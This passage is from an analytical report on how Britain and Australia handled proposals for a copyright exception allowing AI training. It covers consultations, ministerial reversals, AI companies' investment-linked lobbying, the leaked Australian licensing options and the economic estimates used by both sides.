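The figures are therefore poor evidence of what the British public wanted, and no evidence of whether an exception would have helped the economy. They are better evidence of how strongly people felt if they expected to lose from an exception, and of how well their organisations could mobilise them. A minister deciding whether to spend a year taking a bill through Parliament would reasonably want to know both.

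The main question also asked people for their preferred option, so the answers could not reveal a compromise that many of them ranked second. Some supporters of the opt-out described it as such a compromise. TechUK said some of its members saw it as the "minimum bar necessary" to keep Britain competitive, and RELX, which publishes journals and sells analytical tools, thought it could bridge the two sides with the right safeguards. But there is little sign that the creative industries ranked the opt-out second. Some rights holders said they would prefer American fair use to the opt-out, because they expected courts to interpret fair use narrowly.

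### Why technology companies did not defend the opt-out

Several developers of large models opposed the plan because they thought it would restrict them too much. They argued that if opting out was easy, so many rights holders would do it that the exception would have little effect. But Google supported a modified version of the opt-out, along with a separate exception for research, and the IP Federation, which represents innovative companies, urged the government to act "without delay".

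OpenAI was also worried about rights holders who opted out after a developer had collected their work. It said each new training run might then require developers to do another legal review, remove material and retrain. Developers preferred signals that a crawler could read when collecting a work, while rights holders wanted an opt-out that would apply to every copy of it.

Anthropic and the Startup Coalition preferred the broad exception with no opt-out. Anthropic said this exception would provide legal certainty and could help improve safety and reduce bias. The Startup Coalition said the other options would entrench the advantages of large technology companies over start-ups.

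The two sides' objections depended on opposite predictions about whether the opt-out would work. Sony Music Entertainment argued that without a functional opt-out, the government's plan would be the same as the broad exception. Developers feared that a functional one would leave them with little more than they already had. The government accepted in its analysis that either could happen and that it could not say which was more likely. A partly effective opt-out might have avoided both extremes, but mainly by giving developers the works of people who lacked the time or skill to use it. The Creators' Rights Alliance said opting out would be "impossible" for creators with large numbers of works.

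Officials found more problems when they discussed the details with experts. Oliver Ilott, the senior official responsible for AI, gave peers the example of a blogger who quotes a novel in a book review. The novelist may have opted out, but nothing in the blog's code marks the novelist's paragraph for a crawler. Ilott also confirmed the developers' point that an extremely simple opt-out could lead everyone to withdraw their material, which would defeat the purpose of the exception.

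### What universities and libraries wanted

Universities and libraries, which were not fully on either side, already had section 29A, but its limit to non-commercial research caused problems for projects with companies. The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance wanted a broader research purpose that would cover public-private partnerships, transferring knowledge to industry, and checking results. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, said that section 29A could cover some AI training but left researchers uncertain at every stage of a model's life. It suggested letting developers do research freely and requiring licences and transparency when they brought a product to market.

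An opt-out could even have made research harder if it had applied to material that libraries had already paid for. Knowledge Rights 21, which campaigns for access to research, said institutions would have to license again what they could already lawfully read. The BioIndustry Association, which represents life sciences companies, similarly argued that once someone had lawfully acquired information, the right to analyse it should be the same for a machine as for a person.

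The legal scholars Emily Hudson and James Parish suggested an exception focused on uses that advance knowledge rather than those that produce "look-alike essays" and images. It could let a laboratory fine-tune a model on scientific papers without letting a music company train a song generator on other people's recordings. This is close to the reasoning of the Hargreaves review that the law should allow uses that do not trade on a work's creative purpose. A focused exception of this kind was the most popular alternative that respondents proposed themselves, but the percentages did not include it because the consultation had not listed it as an option.

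### The Lords committee and the March 2026 report

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held its own inquiry before the government reported. In January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, gave evidence together. According to the transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, 2026), Nandy said it was "a mistake to start with a preferred model". She said the opt-out had raised problems that the government "had not anticipated or fully understood" and that ministers did not yet know how to solve. Kendall described the process as a "reset moment".

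The committee published *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, 2026) on 6 March. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026), it recommended that the government rule out a commercial exception with an opt-out and take a "licensing-first" approach, in which developers would pay for training material and the law would help a licensing market to grow. The committee also wanted developers to disclose more detail about their training data than the EU requires.

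Three years earlier, the same committee had mentioned the EU's approach as a possible alternative to the Conservative plan. That plan had no opt-out, so adding one looked like a concession to rights holders. By 2026, rights holders had seen how hard the EU's opt-out was to use, and some had licences to sell.

The government published its report on 18 March, the last day the Act allowed. It no longer preferred the exception with an opt-out, and it would not take forward the broader exception "at this time". It did not rule out either of them permanently, as the committee had wanted it to do for the opt-out. It also rejected much of what the creative industries had asked for:

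- It would not apply British copyright law to models that developers had trained abroad, because some companies might withdraw their products from Britain. The courts would continue to decide how existing law treated imported models, starting with the appeal in Getty Images v Stability AI, though Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* warns that the case will leave gaps.
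- It would not intervene in the licensing market for the time being.
- It would work with industry on best practice for disclosing training data, which might inform legislation later.
- It would gather more evidence on alternatives, including a focused exception for research or other uses in the public interest.

Britain therefore kept its existing law, at least for now. The 10 per cent of respondents who had asked for no change came closest to getting what they wanted.

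### Why both plans failed

Press accounts often attribute Labour's reversal to the fame of the plan's opponents. The full headline of IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) names McCartney and John. Lobbying explains the timing better than anything else. Both plans met organised opposition from the creative industries, and both governments retreated within months of it. When Kendall announced the change in UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), she said the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the plan and added, "We have listened."

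But the campaign had an unusual advantage in 2025, because the companies that stood to gain from the exception did not defend it. Kendall told peers that many AI companies, large and small, had opposed the opt-out for reasons of their own. A well-organised group can defeat a compromise much more easily when the other side also wants something else, so we cannot tell from this case whether the creative industries would have beaten a united technology sector. The Conservative plan is a better test, since it offered developers nearly everything they wanted and still failed, but the government abandoned it before many people had used a chatbot and before AI companies had their current influence.

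A lack of evidence made both plans hard to defend, but the evidence had been just as limited when each government announced its plan. In 2023 the government had no published estimate of what its exception would cost the creative industries. The Labour government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offered only an illustration of the likely costs and benefits. It also came out on the same day as Labour's final decision, long after ministers had begun to back away from the plan, so its findings cannot have caused the change of mind.

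Nandy's explanation is plausible in that ministers did learn something about how opt-outs work in practice, but much of this information was available before the consultation. The Hamburg Regional Court had already considered what counted as machine-readable, and the EU still had no agreed standard. If the government had studied the European experience first, it might have asked about the opt-out's design before naming it as the preferred option.

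Changes of minister only partly explain the reversals. Britain had three prime ministers between June 2022 and February 2023, but George Freeman was science minister both when the Conservative government announced its exception and when it withdrew it, with a few months out of office in between. Peter Kyle was technology secretary when Labour launched its consultation, and Kendall replaced him in September 2025. The Guardian had already reported that spring, citing a source close to Kyle, that the opt-out was no longer his preferred option. Nandy was culture secretary throughout. Kendall's appointment probably made it easier for the government to call the original approach a mistake, but the policy had started to change before she arrived.

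The balance of votes in Parliament explains the concessions ministers made better than it explains why they dropped the exception. Labour could win any vote in the Commons, and it rejected Kidron's amendments every time the Lords sent them back. The Conservative plan had failed without any such vote in the Lords. In 2025 peers delayed a bill that the government wanted for other reasons, and ministers offered reports and a deadline to get it through. SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) traces the reporting duty to the creative industries' rejection of the opt-out. The five defeats also gave ministers an idea of how peers would treat a bill to create the exception. Labour had not promised one in its manifesto, so peers would have felt freer to resist it.

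Competition with other countries helps to explain why both governments proposed an exception, but not why they dropped it, since Japan, Singapore and the EU still had more permissive rules in 2023 and 2026. Ministers still worried about investment, and companies kept raising it. At the January hearing, Lord McNally, a committee member, remarked that a large company's witness had mentioned plans to invest £5 billion in Britain, and that such a figure "always carries weight". Opposition to a new exception outweighed the prospect of investment, though that prospect may have discouraged ministers from imposing new duties on developers.

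### Since March 2026

The creative industries have been much less successful at getting new rules than at stopping an exception, most clearly on transparency. More than 90 per cent of those who answered the consultation's question about it wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training material, and the Lords had voted for a transparency duty five times. In January 2026 Nandy said the government had committed to legislating and had not yet heard a reason to change its position. In March the government proposed starting with best practice. In August, after more than 10,000 people had signed Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, it replied that it was still considering what role greater transparency could play and whether a legal duty was appropriate.

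Technology companies had broadly agreed in opposing detailed disclosure, citing cost and trade secrets, and supported general, industry-led transparency instead. Kendall acknowledged in January that larger companies regarded stricter duties as onerous and could "carry on" training in the United States, outside British control. The industry's unity and the threat of work moving abroad may therefore have influenced the government more on transparency than on the exception. The government might also have delayed simply because it could not decide what developers should disclose.

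Kendall had promised four further pieces of work in March:

- a consultation in the summer on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance
- a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn
- a review of how creators can control the use of their work online
- a working group on licensing by independent creators and small organisations

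Progress slowed as a new prime minister took office and reorganised the departments. Kanishka Narayan became Britain's first cabinet-level AI minister in July, with no mention of intellectual property, according to World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister*. In September, Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative MP who chairs the Commons culture committee, told ALCS, a society that collects payments for authors, that "we are no further forward than we were two years ago" (*Dame Caroline Dinenage MP*, ALCS, 2026).

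Dinenage wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, on 13 October to ask when the government would launch the summer consultation on digital replicas, whether the autumn report on labelling was still due, and when the review of creators' control would appear (*AI and copyright*, House of Commons, 2026). She also asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright.

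## How investment offers reopened the question in Australia

Australia refused an exception earlier and more firmly than Britain did. Its attorney-general ruled one out in October 2025, five months before British ministers dropped their preferred option. Anthropic later linked a US$15 billion investment to greater certainty about copyright. Yet by September 2026, the same Australian government was consulting privately on two plans that would let AI companies train on Australian works unless the owners opted out.

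### The Productivity Commission's suggestion

The Productivity Commission, which gives the Australian government independent economic advice, started the dispute in August 2025 with an interim report on data and digital technology. According to MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI*, the report raised three options: keep the law as it was, make licensing easier (for example through collecting societies), or create a fair dealing exception that covered TDM. Fair dealing allows Australians to use works without permission for listed purposes, such as research and news reporting. Grundy explains in *The Productivity Commission is floating AI copyright exemptions* that adding TDM to the list would have made it legal to train large language models on copyrighted Australian works.

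Writers and musicians objected at Senate hearings over the following weeks. The novelist Thomas Keneally told senators, "It's not copy-charity", according to the Australian Society of Authors. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who also writes books, said that developers had no technical need to use copyrighted works as they did and that commercial competition had led them to skirt the law. Stephen King, one of the commissioners, said on 30 September that the report had used copyright as a case study of why Australia should check its existing laws for gaps. His description made the exception sound more tentative than its opponents had assumed.

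Politicians were also divided. The Guardian's *Labor under pressure on plans to regulate AI* (2025) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had stressed the importance of protecting copyright, while Andrew Bragg, the opposition's spokesperson on productivity, urged Australia not to waste its opportunity in AI.

### What the October refusal ruled out

The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, seemed to end the argument on 26 October by ruling out a TDM exception. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, she described the exception as a rule that would let developers use creators' works "for free and without permission". According to the release, ruling it out gave creators certainty.

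The same announcement opened a consultation on other changes to copyright law. A group of industry and creative representatives would examine paid collective licensing for AI, the legal status of material that AI generates, and a cheaper way to bring small claims, according to Mallesons' *Creators first?* (2025). The government had therefore refused to let developers use works without payment or permission, but it had not clearly ruled out letting them use works without permission if they paid.

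Creative organisations disagreed about whether Australia needed extended collective licensing, one of the options in the consultation. It allows a collecting society to license the works of people who have never joined it. Screenrights (2025), a collecting society for film and television, supported the option because it would give smaller copyright holders better access to licensing. The Copyright Agency (2025), which licenses text and images, said it knew of no market failure in its field.

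In December 2025 the Productivity Commission retreated from its earlier suggestion and recommended waiting three years before creating any specific exception for AI. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative industry groups, later reminded the prime minister of this. On 1 April 2026 the government repeated its own position in a reply to an older Senate inquiry, saying it was not considering a TDM exception and was working with stakeholders on ways to encourage innovation while protecting creators (quoted in Copyright Agency, *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry*, 2026).

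### OpenAI invested without a change in the law

The refusal did not stop AI companies from investing. At SXSW Sydney in October 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, committed the company to working with the government on AI infrastructure whether or not Australia relaxed its copyright laws, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI executive says it will invest in Australia*. After Rowland's announcement, another OpenAI executive, Oliver Jay, said the company still wanted to "build alongside Australia", Capital Brief's *OpenAI wants to 'build alongside Australia' as it signals local expansion* reports.

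OpenAI then agreed to become the first major customer of a large data centre that the Australian company NextDC was planning, and launched a national programme called OpenAI for Australia. Emails that the industry department released under freedom of information law (DISR, 2026) show that OpenAI sent officials its plan for the launch and invited suggestions.

These commitments were compatible with the refusal because data centres can be used to train models or to run them. Running a finished model does not require the copied works used in training, so a company can train a model in the United States and use it to answer Australians' questions from Sydney. Copyright law could therefore deter companies from training in Australia but have little effect on other data centre investment. Public arguments about "AI investment" often did not distinguish between training models and running them.

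### Anthropic's meeting with the Treasurer

By March 2026, ministers disagreed about whether to offer more. The Sydney Morning Herald's *Labor Split over Renewed Push for AI* (2026) reported that some wanted data-mining concessions to attract billions of dollars' worth of infrastructure from companies including Anthropic and Google, while others warned against compromising creators' rights.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, in April. Briefing notes that the government later released under freedom of information law record that Amodei had asked to discuss barriers to training in Australia, "particularly copyright reform", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow*.

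Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* reports, drawing on the Australian Financial Review's account of the notes, that Anthropic was proposing to invest US$15 billion (A$21.6 billion). Treasury officials wrote that its investment in model development and associated infrastructure, such as data centres, was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". The company wanted to know what it would owe rights holders. It was particularly concerned about a "long tail" of small rights holders, whose works are hard to identify and license individually.

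The notes record Anthropic asking for both clarity and reform, but not for an outright exemption. Amodei also told a public forum in Canberra that he was not trying to change Australia's mind on copyright, which fits a request for clarity better than a request for reform. Because the notes are officials' summaries, they are better evidence of what the Treasury understood than of exactly what the company demanded.

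Treasury officials noted that American law was unsettled on Anthropic's argument that training was "highly transformative" and therefore fair use. They advised Chalmers to refer Amodei to Rowland's department, which was running the copyright review.

### A fund for creators

The next proposals were to solve the long-tail problem with money. In June, The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026) set out a scheme from Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation, in which companies would obtain a permit to train and a separate fund would support creators. The article called copyright a "time-sensitive blocker" because AI companies were considering Australia for frontier training, but were not on track to agree terms with rights holders and could go elsewhere.

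Press reports soon attributed a similar idea to the companies themselves. *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reported that AI companies had proposed a fund and that Anthropic wanted to be able to train legally in Australia before it listed on the stock exchange. *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (AdNews, 2026) more tentatively described Anthropic as "said to be offering" a pool of money if it could make overall deals with owners through a simple system.

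David Pocock, an independent senator, alleged more specifically that ministers were considering a proposal to give AI companies a copyright carve-out in return for at least A$50 billion of investment in data centres and about A$350 million a year for a creative fund. He called it "the ultimate dirty deal". The government and the ministers he named rejected his description of the proposal as inaccurate, so his figures remain an allegation, unlike the US$15 billion in the Treasury notes.

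Creative industry groups had already organised against any concession. In May, eighteen media and creative organisations, including News Corp and the Australian Writers' Guild, issued a joint statement against reopening the question, arguing that licensing was already working. Lovelace reports that authors and musicians lobbied at Parliament House, where they met the arts minister, Tony Burke. In IMPF's *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (2026), dated 14 July, rights holders pointed out that the permit scheme was unbalanced because it would let companies train on works from all over the world but pay some compensation to Australian creators.

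Albanese answered the next day in a speech that also announced a new Office of AI. *Australia vs. AI* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that he said "not everything produced in Australia is up for grabs". In the most important passage, he went further than Rowland's refusal, saying that companies should not use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI without the artist's control, including over the work's "price and value", and that anything less would be theft. AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) treated this as a firm rejection of the companies' demands.

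### The two options in "AI on Australian Terms"

Two months later, on 15 September, Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential consultation document, "AI on Australian Terms", in the Senate. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes the document's two options.

Under the first option, an AI company would have to make financial deals with enough rights companies. It could then train on any Australian material that the owner had not protected, including works that none of the deals covered. Under the second, a form of extended collective licensing, the company would make deals with collecting societies and other organisations of rights holders. Each deal would cover a type of content, such as music or text, including works by non-members in that industry. Under either option, owners who did not want companies to train on their work would have to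 "digitally protect" it.

| | First option | Second option | EU, Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must a company do before training? | Make deals with enough rights companies | Make deals with organisations representing an industry | Obtain lawful access |
| Which works could it then use? | Any unprotected Australian material | Works by members and non-members in that industry | Any work whose owner has not opted out |
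| Does the company have to pay? | Yes, but not necessarily every owner | Yes, through the organisations | No |
| What must an owner do to refuse? | Protect the work digitally | Protect the work digitally | Reserve the rights, by machine-readable means if the work is online |

Under the first option, an AI company that had deals with several publishers and record labels could copy the pictures of an illustrator who belongs to no collecting society, even though none of those deals covered them. The illustrator would receive nothing unless the government added a fund or another way to pay. Under the second option, a society for visual artists could license the pictures and would owe the illustrator a share, but it would have to find the illustrator before paying.

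The government said it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation. The document listed these among its key principles, along with certainty for everyone involved, "including AI companies".

#### Why critics called it an exception

The proposals drew opposition from both right and left. Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokesperson, called them a TDM exception "with an opt-out bolted on". She wanted the government to enforce existing law and make AI companies negotiate with all rights holders. Her emphasis differed from Bragg's a year earlier, though Bragg had been speaking about the benefits of AI in general. Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens accused the government of secretly consulting on how to appease technology companies.

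More than 60 organisations and individuals, mostly from outside Australia, made the same criticism in a letter that the News Media Alliance (2026) published on 19 October. They called the proposals a "broad TDM exception in all but name" because companies could take works without permission unless the owners acted. They cited the EU as evidence that opt-outs do not work in practice.

The critics were right about permission, because both options would reverse the usual rule that a company has to ask first. Both would also leave individual artists with the practical problems that had weakened the European opt-out. The comparison is less accurate about money, because Article 4 does not require payment. The second option is closer to a compulsory bargain with a collecting society than to a free exception. The first is closer to the critics' description, since a company could meet its obligations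 by paying large rights holders and then also use everyone else's unprotected work.

Neither option would fully keep Albanese's promise. Artists who succeeded in opting out would control whether companies used their work, but those who stayed in would not set its price. Under the first option their work might have no price, and under the second a collecting society would set it.

Critics also thought the proposals would break international agreements. The Digital Creators Coalition argued in November that a fund only for Australians would violate Australia's trade agreement with the United States, which requires each country to treat the other's rights holders as well as its own. This objection is weaker against a collective licence that pays foreign members equally. A former chair of Australia's competition regulator also warned of a constitutional challenge, according to Australasian Lawyer's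 *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). The constitution allows the federal parliament to acquire property only on just terms, so a scheme that took away owners' right to refuse might have to pay them more than a token amount.

### The arguments over licensing

The day before Pocock tabled the document, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told The Australian that the company could not build a training centre in the country under existing law. Mediaweek's *OpenAI's Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026) quotes O'Leary as saying that the company was not ready to discuss such a centre's energy needs without first solving "the gating problem of the copyright barriers". This does not necessarily contradict Lehane's commitment of the previous year, which was about infrastructure in general rather than training specifically.

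Anthropic put its case on the record in a submission to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a parliamentary inquiry that held its first hearing on 6 October. The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) reports that the company said copyright restrictions prevented it from training in Australia. Anthropic asked for targeted exemptions similar to the opt-out model the government was considering, which went further than the request for clarity in the Treasury's notes. It also argued on security grounds that Australia needed advanced models to defend itself against hostile governments and other attackers, and that this included allowing companies to train them there.

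AI companies told the inquiry that they could not make individual agreements with so many rights holders. The public broadcaster ABC called this a fallacy, saying it managed a great many rights and contracts on a much smaller budget. The Copyright Agency had recently licensed Commonwealth Bank's workplace AI tools to use news articles, research papers and book extracts. But a broadcaster generally knows which works it wants to use, and the bank's licence covers a defined collection, so neither example shows how a developer could find the owners of billions of web pages. They do show that a developer could license much of the professionally published material it wants, so the works whose owners are hard to find may justify a narrower rule than one covering everything.

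APRA AMCOS, which licenses music for songwriters and publishers, disputed that companies had tried to obtain licences. It said in its submission to the inquiry that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. Its chief executive, Dean Ormston, responded to O'Leary that investment conditional on a country rewriting its intellectual property law "is not investment", and accused the companies of pressing governments, "one country at a time", to remove an obligation to pay. He said APRA AMCOS wanted training to happen in Australia under licence, and invited developers to say what they needed and negotiate a price.

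Both sides described the same lack of agreements, and each blamed the other for it. Britain's talks on a voluntary code had failed in similar circumstances, when developers could train abroad and the law already favoured rights holders. In September, two of the British campaigners, Beeban Kidron and Ed Newton-Rex, warned Australia against an opt-out (Stan, 2026, *UK campaigners who beat AI copyright plan warn Australia*).

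The Australian campaign kept growing. VicNews' *Opt in to opt out?* (2026) reports that the media union MEAA criticised ministers for meeting executives of OpenAI and Anthropic days after the leak. In *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* (2026), the Authors Guild asked American writers to sign a statement opposing the change because it would affect authors from any country. In November, APRA launched a petition and letter-writing campaign called "Not theirs to take", with supporters including the Australian Society of Authors and the Guardian, according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026).

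### The committee's report and a possible class action

Bledsoe (2026) notes in *WTF now?! #56* that the joint committee first advised Albanese by letter in October, on subjects including copyright and data centres. The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026) reported one senator's concern that the government had interfered with the letter.

The committee's final report followed on 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Recommendation 31 would make it "easier and fairer" for creators and other rights holders to get paid when AI companies train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that do not comply. In related recommendations, the committee called for transparency about training data and protection against AI imitations of people.

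Bansal (2026) notes in *AI is learning from creators' work* that the committee did not explain how payment would work, and that it wanted both to strengthen copyright and to keep Australia attractive to AI investors. Supporters of either option in the leaked document could cite the phrase "easier and fairer", as could anyone who wanted voluntary licences with better enforcement. APRA AMCOS emphasised control rather than payment in *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), which welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work.

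Recommendation 31 also concerns training in Australia, which OpenAI and Anthropic both say the law prevents them from doing. If the government limits the payment scheme to training done in Australia, creators may receive little from it unless these companies start training there. Creators would then have a financial interest in attracting an activity that many of them want to restrict.

Four days before the report, Shine Lawyers announced that it was investigating a possible class action over AI training, which press reports called Australia's first. It is considering claims against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Bansal points out that the lawsuit would conflict with a payment scheme, because the scheme assumes that companies may train if they pay, while the lawsuit would argue that they needed consent. The claimants may struggle if the companies trained their models abroad,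 because Australian copyright law may not cover copying done there.

### Did the investment offers cause the change?

Investment became part of the government's deliberations. The Treasury briefed Chalmers on Anthropic's proposal, and several news outlets reported that ministers disagreed about how much to concede for it. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, were reportedly more receptive, while Rowland and Burke were more protective of creators. Guardian Australia's *AI companies want to water down Australia's copyright laws* also described a divided party. These reports rely heavily on unnamed sources, but they agree with one another and with the Treasury notes on the main point.

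It is harder to show that investment produced the two options. The government's consultation paper included extended collective licensing by October 2025, six months before Amodei met Chalmers, and a collecting society had supported the idea. Such schemes commonly let non-members withdraw their works, so the opt-out in the second option may not have come from AI companies either. The lack of licensing agreements also gave ministers a reason to act regardless of any particular investment.

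The first option is better evidence of the companies' influence. It matches none of the three models Rowland's department was reportedly considering: a statutory licence, collective licensing and voluntary negotiation. It also deals directly with the long tail Anthropic had described to the Treasury, because a company could use small owners' works after making deals with larger ones. But officials could have designed it to address the same problem without agreeing to a trade, and no public document shows a minister accepting changes to the law in return for investment.

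New economic evidence does not explain well why the government reopened the question. The Productivity Commission had recommended waiting three years before making an exception, but the government was considering something close to one within nine months. The Digital Creators Coalition said the government had reversed its position without any material change in the facts. However, the government could have seen an offer of US$15 billion as a material change.

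Investment continued while the law stayed the same. In September Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre deal, reportedly to lease part of a A$32 billion development that a Singaporean company had proposed in Queensland. The local council had not yet approved the development. Information Age reported that Anthropic would probably use the site to run its models, not to train them, unless the law changed. At least some of the infrastructure spending therefore did not depend on new copyright rules, despite the broad wording of the Treasury's notes. Changing the rules could bring Australia model training, and the money and expertise that came with it, rather than data centres as such.

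The timing and the first option make it likely that the offers influenced what the government was willing to consider, but they do not show that the offers caused it to abandon its refusal. Ministers had not introduced a bill by early December 2026. The draft legislation due in early 2027 will show whether they are willing to let companies train on works that no deal covers.

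## What the economic evidence could and could not show

Australian ministers knew how much Anthropic was proposing to invest, but they could not reliably estimate how much of it depended on copyright law. The UK and the EU faced the same problem with much larger numbers. To estimate what an exception is worth, economists have to compare the same economy with and without it, and count the losses as well as the gains. Many of the figures in these disputes measured something else, such as the size of an industry or the total benefit of AI.

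### What British officials tried to measure

The economic case for Labour's opt-out plan of December 2024 relied largely on ratings. In the UK government's *Summary assessment of options*, officials rated the expected effects on businesses, households and the wider economy as positive, negative, neutral or uncertain. In March 2026 the government published the fuller assessment that Parliament had demanded, but it gave no monetary value for any option.

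The main difficulty was predicting what would happen if the law stayed the same. Officials described two possible futures. In one, developers keep training in permissive countries and pay little for works freely available online. In the other, foreign court rulings, new laws abroad or better blocking tools make developers pay for more of those works. An exception would cost British rights holders little in the first future, because they would have few licence fees to lose. In the second, it would cost them more but also attract more developers, because Britain would be one of the more permissive places to train. The costs and benefits therefore depended heavily on what foreign courts and governments did next.

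Officials could not put a value on several other effects:

- how many rights holders would opt out
- what developers would pay for licences, since the parties rarely publish the terms
- whether companies would withdraw their models from Britain if the law required licences for training done abroad
- how far copyright restricts fine-tuning, which means adapting an existing model to a particular task
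- how far copyright discourages other businesses from using AI

The last of these could matter most. Officials used research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to estimate that AI use across the economy could add £55 billion to £140 billion to British output in 2030. They measured output as gross value added (GVA), the value of what an industry produces minus the goods and services it uses up. They also thought AI companies themselves could contribute £20 billion to £90 billion that year, up from £12 billion in 2024. That range assumes growth of 10 to 40 per cent a year, which officials based on earlier technologies such as railways and mobile phones. Neither range is an estimate of what a change in copyright law would do.

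There was much less evidence on copyright itself. In an official survey, about 1 per cent of businesses said that copyright-related legal risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI. British companies' share of the world's notable AI models fell from around 11 per cent in 2010–14 to 3 per cent in 2020–24 and to zero in 2025. Officials pointed out that energy costs and a lack of computing power might also explain this fall. British copyright law became slightly more permissive in 2014, so a change in the law cannot have caused the fall, but the law could still have become a bigger obstacle as developers needed more copyrighted material.

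The government said the evidence and the international situation were changing too fast for monetary estimates, and promised a full assessment alongside any future bill. The pace of change was a fair reason not to publish a single total, but officials could still have published a range for each of the two scenarios, which would have shown which uncertainties mattered most.

### The unpublished cost-benefit analysis

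In 2025 the government's culture department also commissioned a quantitative study, hiring an economic consultancy to carry out a cost-benefit analysis of the four copyright options up to 2035. This kind of analysis converts each option's gains and losses into money, reduces the value of later amounts, and compares the totals. The economist Ruth Towse describes her minor role in the work in *Cost Benefit Analysis, copyright law and AI*. The department regarded the study as sensitive and had not published it when she wrote.

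Towse gives only the broad result of the analysis, that stronger protection for the creative industries means slower economic growth. This result follows largely from the forecasts used. If AI companies are forecast to grow faster than creative ones, a policy that favours AI will produce higher projected output by 2035. But the forecasts for AI rest on a very short record. Official figures put the output of specialist AI firms at £1.2 billion in 2023 and £2.2 billion in 2024, and Towse calls projections from so little data "questionable, to say the least".

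The evidence on consumers was also weak. A survey for the study found that people preferred creative work by humans to work by AI, but nobody knows how far they will act on this preference when AI products are cheaper. The study's method leaves out much of what creators were asking for. It counts an illustrator's lost income because the illustrator will spend less, but it gives no value to the illustrator's wish to refuse to have their work mined.

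### Comparing the size of two industries

Opponents of an exception often simply compared the size of the creative industries with that of the AI sector. In its March 2026 report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee compared the £124 billion that the creative industries contributed in 2023 with the AI sector's £12 billion in 2024. The committee called weakening copyright to attract AI investment "a very poor bet".

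These figures compare the sizes of the two sectors but don't measure how an exception would affect either one. The comparison would be the same whether an exception reduced creative output by 0.1 per cent (£124 million) or by 10 per cent, which is more than the AI sector's entire contribution.

The two sectors also overlap. The government's newer figure for the creative industries is £146 billion, but £62 billion of this comes from IT, software and computer services, a category that includes many AI companies. Without that category, the total is £84 billion. The £12 billion for AI is also a poor measure of AI's potential benefits, because most of them would go to the businesses and people who use it.

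Another official estimate covers creative output that is "exposed" to AI, through either unauthorised use of works or competition from AI products. Towse reproduces a table that puts this at £34.2 billion in 2030, or 22 per cent of the creative industries' projected output. For publishing the share is 65 per cent. Exposed output is not necessarily lost, since a publisher might use AI to cut its costs. The table's categories add up to roughly £34 billion, so Towse's commentary is wrong to treat £34.2 billion as the whole sector's output and only 22 per cent of it, about £7.5 billion, as exposed.

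Supporters of AI quote totals in a similar way. *Permission to learn*, a paper from the think tank Onward, includes a forecast that AI could add £550 billion to the British economy by 2035. That is the value of AI as a whole, and Britain would get much of it under any copyright law that let people use foreign models.

### Estimates of what an exception would be worth

#### Public First's £220 billion

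Microsoft commissioned the best-known British estimate from the research company Public First, which published it in early 2026. Public First estimated that AI would contribute £510 billion to Britain's annual gross domestic product (GDP) by 2035 if the country adopted a commercial exception with no opt-out, and £290 billion if developers and other businesses needed licences for all copyrighted content. The widely quoted loss of £220 billion is the difference between these two figures.

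Britain has never had the exception that Public First used as its baseline. The law already requires a licence for most commercial mining, and AI makes the economy larger in all of Public First's scenarios. The £220 billion is therefore a gain the country might miss rather than a loss of existing income.

The researchers divided jobs into tasks and estimated how much AI could help with each one. They judged how much this help depended on fine-tuning, custom models or access to outside data, and lowered their estimates where stricter rules would cause costs, delays or legal doubt. In the strictest scenario, they assumed that British businesses would get new models later than businesses in the EU. They also assumed that ordinary chatbots would work less well, because rights holders could challenge the analysis of their content and cautious firms would avoid some tasks. This scenario is harsher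 than keeping the existing law, which has not stopped British businesses from using models trained in America.

Public First left licensing income out of the model. It expected this income to rise under stricter rules, but probably not by enough to make up for the loss. Some of this income would come into Britain from abroad. The government counted about 14 major licensing deals in 2024 by content companies with British parent companies, all with American AI companies.

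Public First was also inconsistent about the size of the loss. Its summary puts the loss at 43 per cent of AI's potential contribution, which matches £220 billion out of £510 billion, but elsewhere it says a quarter of the benefit is at risk.

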